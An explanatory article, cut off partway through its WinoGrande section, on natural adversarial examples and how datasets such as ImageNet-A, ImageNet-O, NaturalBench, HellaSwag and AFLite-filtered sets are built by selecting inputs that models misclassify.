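# Natural adversarial examples: what filtering real data against a model shows about its failures

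## What a natural adversarial example is

A natural adversarial example is a real, unmodified input that someone selected because a machine-learning model got it wrong. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) made a test set of this kind, ImageNet-A, from ordinary photographs that a widely used image-recognition model had misidentified. Other researchers have gathered web pages and written questions in much the same way. These collections are deliberately unrepresentative. They leave out the inputs the model handled well and gather its failures so that people can study them and test other models on them.

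The model is usually a classifier, which takes an input such as a photograph or a web page and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developers train it on labeled examples, adjusting it until its answers mostly match the labels. They then evaluate it on a test set of labeled examples that were not used in training. Accuracy is the share of the test set that the classifier labels correctly. Most classifiers also return a confidence between 0 and 1 for the chosen label, usually the largest of the probabilities the model assigns to the labels on the list.

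High test accuracy predicts good results on new inputs only if those inputs resemble the test set. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow described the traditional assumption that training and test examples all come independently from the same source. In practice, test sets tend to hold clean, typical pictures, while people take unusual ones with their phones.

The candidate pool is the set of inputs gathered before any filtering. The filter model is the model whose mistakes decide which candidates stay, and the candidates that stay are the kept examples. Suppose the pool holds N inputs, and the filter model returns f(x) for an input x with correct label y. The simplest filter keeps every x for which f(x) ≠ y. The yield is the number of kept examples divided by N. For example, if a group collects 10,000 photographs of owls and keeps the 400 that a classifier calls something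 else, the yield is 4%. Adversarial filtering is the general name for selecting examples by a model's mistakes, and it also covers the milder procedure of discarding only the examples that a model handles easily.

An evaluator is any model whose output someone uses to judge an input. Evaluators include classifiers, judge models, which are language models that grade answers, and reward models, which score answers so that another model can be trained to get high scores. All of them can have natural adversarial examples. For a judge model, one would be a bad answer that gets a high score even though nobody wrote it to cause a wrong score.

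### Perturbing, writing, generating and selecting

There are four ways to obtain an input that a model gets wrong. Most research on adversarial examples has used the first, which is to perturb an input that the model gets right. The standard illustration, in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), starts with a photograph of a panda. The attacker adds a faint, calculated pattern to the pixels, and the classifier then labels the image a gibbon with high confidence. Given an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ, with size below some limit ε, that maximizes the loss L(x + δ, y), a measure of how wrong the model is.

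The limit on the size of the change lets researchers reuse the original labels. To count a model's errors on altered images, they need the right answer for each one, and paying people to label them all is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the altered panda image still shows a panda, so its original label still applies. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the aim is to keep the change invisible. In principle, researchers would like to test a model on every possible image, but they have no way of labeling them all.

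A second way is to have a person write the input. For Adversarial NLI, people wrote statements about a passage while a live model classified whether each statement followed from it, and the statements the model got wrong went into the dataset. A model can also write the input. SWAG and HellaSwag are sets of multiple-choice questions about how a described scene continues. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and a filter discarded those that a classifier could easily tell from the true one.

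The remaining way is to search existing inputs and keep the ones the model gets wrong. A program can do the searching, as with ImageNet-A, or people can. Android Police's *Machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet* (2021) describes a 2021 Google contest that invited researchers and enthusiasts to search Open Images, a public collection of photographs, for pictures under 24 labels that models get confidently wrong. Some pictures would show something rare, such as an obscure breed of dog. Others would have an angle or framing that might confuse viewers until they considered the context.

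Only this last way produces natural adversarial examples in the strict sense. ImageNet-A qualifies, as does its companion ImageNet-O, which consists of real pictures of things outside a classifier's list of labels. Pictures that met the Google contest's requirements would also qualify. Adversarial NLI, SWAG and HellaSwag are natural only in a looser sense. Their text is ordinary English that no one altered afterward, but a person or a program composed at least part of each item for the dataset. A misjudged photograph from a public website proves that an input the model would fail on already existed, whereas a misjudged sentence that a paid writer produced on the twentieth attempt proves only that someone could produce such an input.

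Unlike a perturbed image, a found photograph has no correctly classified original to take its label from, so a person has to label it. If that label is wrong, a correct prediction will count as an error and the filter will keep the photograph.

### The attacker's intent

The word "adversarial" suggests an adversary, and the most widely quoted definition includes one. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples", first used it for altered images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) still used it for examples from a dataset altered by small worst-case perturbations. By 2017 the definition had widened, and an OpenAI post that Goodfellow co-wrote applied the term to inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", without mentioning alteration.

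Goodfellow later explained what this includes, using a photograph of an apple inside a mesh bag. A state-of-the-art vision model gave the picture a single tag, "material". Goodfellow's family was unsure too, though they could tell it was fruit and their top guess was an apple. Although nobody had altered the picture, Goodfellow counts it as an adversarial example because the photographer had looked for a strange setting that would fool the model. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted the same definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and concluded that whether an input is adversarial depends on who supplied it, and that the input itself need not be special in any way.

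Gilmer and colleagues also described a range of freedom an attacker might have, from receiving a random image and changing it only in ways no person could detect, to submitting anything at all. Someone who searches for an image the model gets wrong and submits it unaltered is much closer to the second end, because they chose the image. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling case. Their discussion of stop signs shows why failures deserve attention even without an attacker. Detectors are imperfect, so they will miss some ordinary, undamaged stop signs, and the designers of a self-driving car must plan for that whether or not anyone puts stickers on signs.

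Natural adversarial examples fit the intent-based definition only if it is read loosely. Most of the people who posted their animal photographs online weren't trying to fool a classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the definition and address this problem by noting that real-world images may be chosen adversarially, so the intent that counts is that of the person who ran the filter, not the person who made the image.

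The two notions also differ over whether an example has to succeed in causing a mistake. On Goodfellow's account, an adversarial example is meant to cause a mistake but may fail to. Goodfellow points out that if success were required, a model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 1 by definition. Whoever builds a set of natural adversarial examples removes everything the filter model gets right, so that model's accuracy on the remaining examples is zero or very close to it. This score results from the selection procedure and doesn't measure how good the model is. A score on the same examples is informative for a model that wasn't used to select them.

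Official usage has kept the narrower meaning. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, describes adversarial examples as samples that attackers have modified but that still resemble the originals. It treats inaccuracy in non-adversarial use as outside the field's scope. By that standard, a model's mistakes on the ImageNet-A photographs are ordinary errors. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a dissertation by one of the researchers behind ImageNet-A, uses the term in both senses. Its background chapter defines adversarial examples as modifications to inputs, while its introduction calls the ImageNet-A images "hard-negative examples or natural adversarial examples", of which the first name is much older.

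### Hard negative mining

In the mid-1990s, Kah-Kay Sung and Tomaso Poggio were building a face detector at MIT. It slid a 19-by-19-pixel window over a picture at many positions and scales, and decided whether each window held a face. Training such a system requires examples of faces, which were scarce but easy to collect, and examples of non-faces. Any window from a picture with no face in it is a valid non-face example, so the supply is practically endless. In *Example Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection*, Sung and Poggio (1994) remarked that one can easily correct a detector's errors by training it further on the patterns it misclassified.

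Sung (1996), in *Learning and Example Selection for Object and Pattern Detection*, turned the remark into a procedure called "boot-strap". The procedure first trains the detector with a small and possibly unrepresentative set of non-faces, then runs it on pictures that contain no faces, so every detection is a mistake. It adds those mistakes to the training set, retrains the detector, and repeats. Nobody has to label the detections, because the right answer for every window is known in advance.

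Sung then compared two detectors, each trained on the same 4,150 face patterns and roughly 40,000 non-face patterns. One detector's non-faces included about 6,000 mistakes from an earlier round, while the other's were all random. On 23 cluttered pictures containing 147 faces, the detector trained on its own mistakes raised 13 false alarms and missed 23 faces, while the random detector raised 44 false alarms and missed 15 faces. Sung attributed the extra misses to selecting better non-faces without changing the faces. Training on mistakes still reduced total errors from 59 to 36, even though the random detector had the advantage of a design based partly on the mined mistakes.

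The technique spread through object detection and became known as hard negative mining, where a "negative" is an example without the object in it. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces this history and explains that mining is useful because a detector that slides a window over a picture may have to classify 100,000 background examples for every object, nearly all of them easy. For one family of models, support vector machines, a form of mining provably arrives at the same solution as training on the entire dataset. The paper's own version selects examples continuously, ranking the regions of each picture by how badly the current model does on them and training on the worst.

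All this work puts the mistakes back into training. Nobody presented them as a finding about the detector or needed to ask whether they were typical.

### Beat the Machine

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost collected a model's mistakes to learn what it was getting wrong. They give the example of a company that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. If its classifier passes such a page as harmless, the company will probably never find out. Checking random pages finds few of these mistakes. Suppose one page in a thousand contains hate speech, and the classifier is right about 95% of the pages of each kind. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 will contain hate speech, and the classifier will miss one of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless pages. Checking only the pages on which the model has low confidence finds more errors, but *Beat the Machine*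 calls these "known unknowns". Its "unknown unknowns" are the cases where the model is confident and wrong.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk submitted addresses of web pages that they thought would fool a classifier for offensive content. Other people judged the pages, and a confirmed miss earned up to 50 cents. Because the workers found the pages rather than constructing them, the pages are natural adversarial examples in the strict sense, and they predate ImageNet-A by some years. The scheme took several attempts to get right. At first workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. Once the classifier answered immediately, many sent in harmless pages that it flagged as offensive, because those were easier to find, and some cheated. The final design set a separate task for each type of error and paid more when the model had been more confident.

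The hate-speech classifier misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted, against 9% in a conventional check that sampled evenly across the range of confidence. For an adult-content classifier, the figures were a little over 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors that workers found were severe, meaning the model classified an offensive page as harmless with full confidence.

Attenberg and colleagues also asked whether these misses were isolated. They trained a new model to tell the offensive pages from the harmless ones among the workers' finds. It did well, which they took as a sign that the original classifier was failing systematically over whole regions of the input space. The inference is reasonable, but the workers may have contributed to the pattern. They were paid for each miss, so a worker who found one topic that produced misses had good reason to submit more pages on it.

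### Whether a failure exists and how often it occurs

Any collection made this way raises the questions of whether a failure exists and how often it occurs. One kept example with a correct label is enough to show that a failure exists, and sometimes that is all anyone needs to know. Goodfellow describes a "test set attack", in which an attacker searches for a single mistake and then sends that same input every time. A very low error rate doesn't protect against such an attacker.

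The advertising company needs the second answer, but its arithmetic gives two versions of it. The hypothetical classifier misses 5% of hate-speech pages, and it lets through one hate-speech page in every 20,000 pages on the web. Both figures are correct. A failure rate is the share of inputs from a stated source that a model gets wrong, when those inputs weren't selected using the model's errors. Here one source is hate-speech pages and the other is all web pages. The 27% from the experiment is the success rate of people who were trying to find errors, so it would rise with their skill or pay even if the classifier stayed the same. Calculating a failure rate from kept examples requires at least the size of the candidate pool, an account of where the candidates came from, and correct labels.

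## How ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O were filtered from real images

Hendrycks and colleagues published the size of the candidate pool for one ImageNet-A class, dragonflies, and the number of photographs left after each filtering step. These counts show which parts of the result come from the classifier and which from the people running it.

ImageNet is a large public collection of labeled photographs. Most image classifiers train on a part of it called ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a harder test than ImageNet's own because a classifier can get many ordinary pictures right without relying on the object. For example, cows tend to stand in green pastures, so a classifier can label a picture "cow" mostly because of the grass. Removing every picture that a classifier gets right also removes those it gets right through such shortcuts.

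### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

ImageNet-A covers 200 of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them so that confusing any two would be an egregious error. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is egregious, but confusing Norwich and Norfolk terriers, which are separate classes in ImageNet-1K, is forgivable. The researchers also avoided rare classes, objects such as iPods whose appearance has changed since 2012, vague classes such as "spiral", common backdrops such as "valley", and groups that tend to overlap, such as "bee", "bee house" and "honeycomb".

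The researchers then downloaded photographs, relying on users' labels and tags. Their sources included iNaturalist, a site where people post and identify wildlife, the photo-sharing site Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. ImageNet's own test images would not have been enough, because the first round of filtering would have left some classes with no images. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist.

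The filter models were two versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier that the researchers chose because it is widely used. Both had learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers trained one further on just the 200 classes and ignored the other's outputs for the remaining 800. Each version classified ten crops of every photograph. The researchers deleted a photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925 dragonfly photographs, about 11% of the pool.

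The 15% limit applies only to confidence in the correct class. An even spread of confidence across 200 classes would give each class 0.5%, so the limit removes near misses. A photograph could stay even if both versions had low confidence in every class, because the limit doesn't require high confidence in the wrong answer.

Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were far more common than others. In a second round of filtering, Hendrycks and colleagues therefore let each confusion appear at most 15 times, which cut the number of dragonfly images to 1,452. With that cap, the remaining dragonfly images must have received at least 97 different wrong labels, out of 199 possible ones. The cap gives the set a wide variety of errors, but it also removes information about which errors were common, because a confusion that occurred 15 times in the pool and one that occurred 3,000 times both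 keep 15 images.

Graduate students who had memorized the classes then went through the shortlist by hand, picking clear photographs that showed only one of the classes. Building ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O this way took several months. The students chose 80 dragonflies and could have chosen hundreds more with more time. A photograph they left out may have had nothing wrong with it, so the final count depends on the students' labor as well as on the classifier, and 80 out of 81,413 is not an estimate of how often a ResNet-50 fails on dragonflies.

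The finished ImageNet-A set has 7,500 images and is still in use. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) draws natural adversarial examples from it to audit vision-language models, which take both images and text as input.

### How the kept photographs differ from ordinary ones

Hendrycks and colleagues measured the difference between ImageNet-A and ImageNet with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the FID compares the averages of those numbers, and how they vary together, across two sets of images. If the sets have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the distance is ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½), which is zero when the means and covariances match. The FID between ImageNet's validation and test sets is about 0.99. ImageNet-A is 50.40 from the validation set and about 50.25 from the test set.

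The gap is large, but the filter may not account for all of it, because the photographs also come from different sources than ImageNet's. The FID compares only the finished collections, so it can't separate the two effects.

People can still recognize most of the images. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students would get about 90% right, roughly what ordinary classifiers score on standard ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. The students knew the class list well, so the estimate applies to trained people.

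After viewing tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues described several recurring kinds of mistake. Classifiers overgeneralized some concepts, treating metal as a sign of a sundial and thin radiating lines as a sign of a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. They also relied on color and texture. One classifier confidently labeled a picture "banana", then got it right after the researchers changed the colors. Classifiers associated backgrounds with objects, such as leafy branches with capuchin monkeys, snow with shovels, and wood with nails. Their predictions could also change drastically between similar pictures. For different frames of a swimming alligator, they predicted a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

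These observations come from looking at mistakes, without counting how often each kind occurs. The filter also removed photographs in which leafy branches helped a classifier recognize a monkey, but it could keep those in which branches led the classifier to call some other animal a monkey. The kept examples therefore show that backgrounds influence the predictions, but not whether that influence does more harm than good.

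### Busy backgrounds and small objects

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, objected that ImageNet-A mixes several causes of difficulty. They compared its stingrays and red foxes with ImageNet's. The animals in ImageNet-A often took up less of the picture, their surroundings were more cluttered, and some were in odd settings, such as stingrays lying on a shore. The researchers also mapped which regions of 100 random ImageNet-A images most influenced a classifier's predictions. In about 70% of the images the classifier got wrong, those regions didn't overlap the object at all.

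To test whether the objects' surroundings caused the errors, Li and colleagues had ten volunteers crop the images to the labeled object. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25% on the resulting 7,373 crops. Cropping removes background, but it also enlarges the object because the classifier resizes every input to the same dimensions. When the researchers kept each object at about its original size, accuracy was 17%. They attributed those 17 points mainly to the missing background and the other 8 mainly to the larger object.

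Part of ResNet-50's gain was inevitable because its accuracy started at zero. But classifiers not used in the filtering also improved. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, went from 6% to 35%, and EfficientNet-B7, a stronger model, went from 38% to 49%. Background and size are therefore real causes of failure on these images.

Li and colleagues accept that an ideal classifier would cope with a small object or an unusual setting, but they argue that in practice classifiers often work inside larger systems in which another component locates the object first. They reject outright only images with several objects, such as a lynx photographed with chairs. Their result leaves most of ImageNet-A valid as a test, but a developer can't tell from a low score whether a classifier needs to get better at finding objects or at recognizing them.

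Their own remedy was a smaller set, ImageNet-A-Plus. They dropped images with very small objects, ran ResNet-50 on the crops, removed those it now recognized, and restored about as much background as ImageNet pictures of the same class usually have. This left 3,286 images. Two people who had trained on the classes but had never seen ImageNet-A scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 of them. Those scores are well below the 90% estimate for the full set, even though the backgrounds were simpler. Removing the crops that ResNet-50 could recognize may also have removed many that were easy for people.

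Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, found that framing also affected accuracy on ImageNet-A. Enlarging each picture and keeping only its center raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. They worried that a model could improve on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom in on the center, without getting better at recognizing objects in unusual forms.

They then built a set meant to exclude images that a model gets wrong only because of how the object is framed. They filtered with a version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well text matches an image. For each candidate they made 324 versions, at 36 sizes and nine positions, and kept the image only if CLIP mislabeled every one. Mislabeling all 324 is much better evidence that CLIP can't match the image to its label than getting one right would be that CLIP recognized the object, because naming a different class each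 time would cover almost a third of the 1,000 classes.

The filter kept 13,925 images, but some may have failed because their labels were wrong, which zooming can't fix. Taesiri and colleagues removed 295 unusable images, including an entirely black picture labeled "great white shark". They then dropped 2,280 images whose labels reviewers didn't accept, and 370 from classes that are hard to tell apart, such as "tub" and "bathtub". The final ImageNet-Hard has 10,980 images. Not all of them are natural adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the candidates came from existing test sets and included photographs with artificial fog, frost or noise.

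### Unknown objects in ImageNet-O

Unlike ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O contains pictures that fit none of the classifier's classes. Hendrycks and colleagues took the candidates from ImageNet-22K, a much larger version of ImageNet, after removing the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K. Earlier tests with out-of-class images had used close-ups of textures, pictures of scenes or synthetic blobs, some of which a program could tell from ordinary photographs by simple image statistics. ImageNet-22K came from the same collection process as ImageNet-1K, so its pictures differ mainly in what they show. For example, ImageNet-O has pictures of Tyrannosaurus rex, which is not an ImageNet-1K class, although triceratops is.

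A classifier trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes has no output for "none of these", so the best it can do with an object outside those classes is give a low-confidence prediction. To build ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues kept pictures of such objects that a ResNet-50 assigned to a known class with high confidence. They then chose 2,000 clear ones by hand.

The two filters select opposite errors. ImageNet-A keeps images for which the classifier gives the correct class low confidence, so it collects objects that the classifier failed to recognize. ImageNet-O images have no correct class, because the objects in them belong to none of the classes the classifier can choose from. Its filter keeps images for which the classifier gives some class high confidence, so it collects unknown objects that were misclassified as known ones. For example, spreading confidence thinly over 40 classes is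 the right behavior when the image shows an unknown object, but it is a failure of the kind ImageNet-A collects when the image shows a dragonfly and "dragonfly" isn't the classifier's first choice.

Every label a classifier gives the 2,000 unknown pictures is wrong, so accuracy can't be the measure here. Hendrycks and colleagues instead mixed these pictures with ImageNet validation pictures of 200 known classes and ranked them all by confidence, lowest first. A good classifier puts the unknown pictures at the top. At any cutoff, precision is the share of pictures above it that are unknown, and recall is the share of all the unknown pictures that are above it. Precision and recall trace a curve as the cutoff moves down the ranking, and the score is the area under that curve, with a maximum of 100%. For this measure they cite *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*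 by Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), who warn that the more common ROC plot can mislead when one group greatly outnumbers the other.

The chance level is set by the share of unknown pictures in the mixture. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so 200 classes supply 10,000 known pictures, and the 2,000 unknown pictures make up 16.67% of the total. A random ranking has a precision near 16.67% at every cutoff, so the area under the precision-recall curve is about the same. A classifier that was more confident about every unknown picture than about any known one would score roughly 8.8%. A ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch scored 16.2%, about as good as a random ranking. Adding more known pictures would lower the chance level, so scores from mixtures with different proportions aren't directly comparable.

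Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, criticize ImageNet-O for defining difficulty by one classifier and one measure of confidence. They instead build a separate test for each classifier. For every unknown class, they average the classifier's confidence over 150 images. They then rank the classes by this average, take groups of 1,000 at eleven levels of difficulty, and test the classifier on 50 other images from each class. Because the test images are not used for selection, no image enters the test just because the classifier happened to be confident about it.

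Researchers can also find hard pictures of unknown objects without a filter model. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined 2,597 images from ImageNet's validation set that an earlier relabeling project had failed to assign to any class. Using reverse image searches and AI-written descriptions, they established that 655 of these show something outside the 1,000 classes. One is a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. ImageNet's annotators had mistakenly accepted all 655 as known objects. When Rozumnyi and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures passed as known, at least 51% of the unknown ones also passed, whichever classifier and detection method they used. Conversely, *In or Out?* (2023) documents known objects in sets of supposedly unknown pictures, which penalize a model for recognizing those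 objects correctly.

### Object detectors and vision-language models

Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, applied the same idea to object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. Their filter model, EfficientDet-D7, had learned 80 everyday categories from the MSCOCO dataset. They ran it on Open Images, the collection used in the 2021 Google contest, and looked for boxes predicted with confidence above 0.8 that either matched no labeled object or matched one but carried the wrong label. A predicted box matched an object if the area it shared with the object's own box was more than half the total area the two boxes covered. Lau and colleagues ignored objects that the detector missed altogether, because such misses are common in crowded scenes.

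The filter kept 43,860 images, but many of the apparent errors might not have been real. Open Images doesn't have a box for every object, so if a horse was boxed but the pig beside it wasn't, a detector that correctly found the pig would seem to have made a mistake. Five annotators therefore checked each image, confirming the label and rejecting objects that were blurry, partly hidden, badly boxed or only depictions, such as a drawing. By majority vote they kept 7,934 images, or 18.1%. In many of these, the detector gave a known label to something outside its 80 categories, such as "airplane" for a shark or "clock" for a coin, which is a false acceptance like those in ImageNet-O.

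The cause of these failures differed from the causes that Hendrycks and colleagues emphasized. Lau and colleagues cut objects out of their pictures, pasted them onto new backgrounds, such as a forest, a beach and the sky, and found that another detector's confidence hardly changed. When they swapped patches inside the boxes found by EfficientDet-D7 until the shapes were barely recognizable, confidence fell only modestly. They concluded that detectors rely heavily on texture and small parts and make too little use of the background, which would have shown that the "airplane" was underwater. One likely reason is that detectors learn from boxes that mark where each object is, whereas classifiers learn to associate a label with the whole picture. The failures in a filtered set therefore depend on the kind of model used to filter it as well as on the photographs that exist.

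A vision-language model's mistakes in answering questions about images depend on both the image and the question. *NaturalBench* (2024) found the images first. It took two captioned photographs and had CLIP score each image against both captions. The pair counted as a mismatch if any image or caption scored higher with the wrong partner than with its own. Using CLIP and a second model, BLIP-2, *NaturalBench* found about 2,000 mismatched pairs in a collection of Flickr photographs. Annotators discarded around 800 in which one caption fitted both images. ChatGPT then used the captions to write questions with different answers for the two images, and *NaturalBench* kept a question only if two annotators agreed on the answers.

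Adding a second source of photographs brought the set to 7,600 English examples. Each group combines two images with two questions, so a model that ignores the images can't do well. People got all four combinations right in 92.1% of groups, compared with 6.3% by chance. The images are real and unaltered, but a model wrote the questions, so the examples are natural only in the looser sense. According to *NaturalBench*, the method targets no particular question-answering model, but it is only partly independent of the models tested, because many of them use a version of CLIP to process images and BLIP-2 is itself one of them.

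*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) selects images for its test set, MMVP, without using labels or captions. It compares CLIP, a model that learned from images with text, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Both models turn images into lists of numbers. The filter selects pairs of photographs with a similarity above 0.95 according to CLIP and below 0.6 according to DINOv2, where 1 is the maximum. If two photographs look clearly different but CLIP represents them almost identically, it has probably lost some detail that distinguishes them. The researchers inspected such pairs for the missing detail and wrote 300 questions about 150 pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

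They then had GPT-4 look for general patterns in the questions, and it identified nine, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. People wrote the questions after comparing the photographs by eye, so the nine patterns reflect the differences those people noticed as well as the details CLIP loses.

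## How text datasets are filtered automatically

A text model can guess the answer from the wording, much as an image classifier can label a picture "cow" because of the grass. The problem is easier to detect in text, because researchers can delete the part of the input that should determine the answer and check whether the model still gets it right. Automatic filters for text grew out of experiments like these.

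### Annotation artifacts

SNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or can't be true (contradiction). Paid workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained and tested a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of the test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

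The classifier relied on annotation artifacts, patterns that the workers introduced by reusing the same few strategies. They often used negation to write contradictions, so "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction. "Cat" did too, probably because many premises describe dogs. For entailments, workers replaced "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument", and for neutral hypotheses they added a purpose or a reason. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their sample entailment mentioned "animals outdoors".

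Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into the examples their premise-blind classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models that did see the premises scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second.

Keeping only the second group would be a simple adversarial filter, but Gururangan and colleagues warned against relying on it. An artifact comes from the proportions of the dataset, so it doesn't make any single example wrong. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, which is a new artifact. Some easy examples also test real inference, such as knowing that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggested that balancing the cues across the labels might work better.

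*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypotheses written by language models also contain artifacts. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's, so the models may produce similar artifacts. SNLI still has its old cues. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the words that indicated a contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

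### Replacing the easy wrong answers

In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) tried to remove such cues automatically. Each of their 113,000 questions gives a caption from a video and the start of the next caption, followed by four possible endings. The right ending is usually the one from the actual caption. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each context, and a filter chose among them.

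The filter worked in rounds, with nine wrong endings assigned to each context at a time. In every round, the program trained a group of classifiers on a random 80% of the contexts to tell real endings from machine-written ones, then ran them on the other 20%. A wrong ending counted as easy if the classifiers scored the real ending above it. The program replaced up to two easy endings per context with reserve endings that the classifiers scored higher. The classifiers used stylistic features such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Workers then checked the results, and a question normally stayed in the dataset only if a worker ranked the real ending first or second out of six.

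People answered 88% of SWAG's questions correctly, and the best model at the time got under 60%. Then BERT, a larger language model from Google, reached 86.7%. To find out why, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, trained and tested BERT on the endings without the context, and it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. The machine-written endings evidently differed from the real ones in ways that SWAG's style classifiers had missed.

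HellaSwag reran the filter with BERT as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, because too few of the endings were convincing. On endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, it fell below 30%. The quality of the text this kind of filter selects from therefore limits how difficult it can make a dataset.

HellaSwag used GPT to generate endings and BERT to filter them, and it added how-to articles from the website WikiHow. Zellers and colleagues chose a length of text at which people found GPT's endings nonsensical but BERT often failed to distinguish them from real ones. BERT scored 47.3% on the finished set, compared with 95.6% for people. Other models also did badly, including one that had reached 59% on SWAG but scored 33.3% on HellaSwag.

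These questions are natural adversarial examples only in the looser sense, because a model wrote the wrong endings. When BERT gets one wrong, it has chosen a nonsensical ending written by GPT over one written by a person. That doesn't necessarily mean it would fail on existing text.

### AFLite

The next filter needed no machine-written text. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, introduced AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, which takes a finished dataset and only removes examples. It works as follows:

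1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the dataset and set that part aside. Use the model to turn each remaining example into a fixed list of numbers, its representation.
2. Train a linear classifier, which predicts the label from a weighted sum of those numbers, on a random subset of the examples. Have it predict the labels of all the examples outside the subset. Repeat this with many random subsets.
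3. Score each example by the share of these held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Among the examples that score at least τ, remove the k highest.
5. Go back to step 2 with the remaining examples. Stop when a round removes fewer than k, or when the dataset has shrunk to a preset size.

The classifiers are tested on held-out examples because a classifier can memorize the ones it trains on. If it is right about an example it has never seen, it must have learned how to answer from the other examples. The method takes little compute because the large model produces the representations once, and only the small classifiers need retraining.

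This toy case uses invented scores for five SNLI-style examples, each with 20 held-out predictions per round, with τ = 0.75 and k = 2.

| Hypothesis | Correct label | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is outside. | contradiction | 19/20 = 0.95 | already removed |
| The man is not eating. | contradiction | 17/20 = 0.85 | already removed |
| A person is outdoors. | entailment | 16/20 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
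| A man is waiting for a friend. | neutral | 9/20 = 0.45 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Nobody is sitting down. | entailment | 2/20 = 0.10 | 7/20 = 0.35 |

Three examples meet the 0.75 threshold in the first round, but the program removes only the two with the highest scores. In the second round, only the third example meets the threshold. The program removes it and stops because fewer than two examples qualified. The last example started with a very low score because "nobody" usually signaled a contradiction. Its score rose after the examples that taught that cue were removed.

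"Nobody" now appears only with an entailment, the kind of new artifact Gururangan and colleagues predicted. In a large dataset, later rounds could filter it out, because retrained classifiers would learn the new cue and give high scores to examples that contain it. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) compared AFLite with a filter that used one model and a single pass. Both filters left the same number of SNLI examples. RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, scored 72.1% after the single pass and 62.6% after AFLite.

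Le Bras and colleagues also defined the ideal filter that AFLite approximates. It would find the subset S of the dataset, with at least n examples, that minimizes R(S), the average held-out accuracy of the simple classifiers over random splits of S. There are far too many subsets to try, but R(S) is a sum of contributions from individual examples, so AFLite repeatedly removes the examples that contribute most.

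### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues built AFLite to make a harder version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 problems written by experts. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", the reader has to decide what "it" refers to. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. By 2019, models were scoring around 90% on a variant of the challenge, and the researchers suspected that the wording was helping the models.

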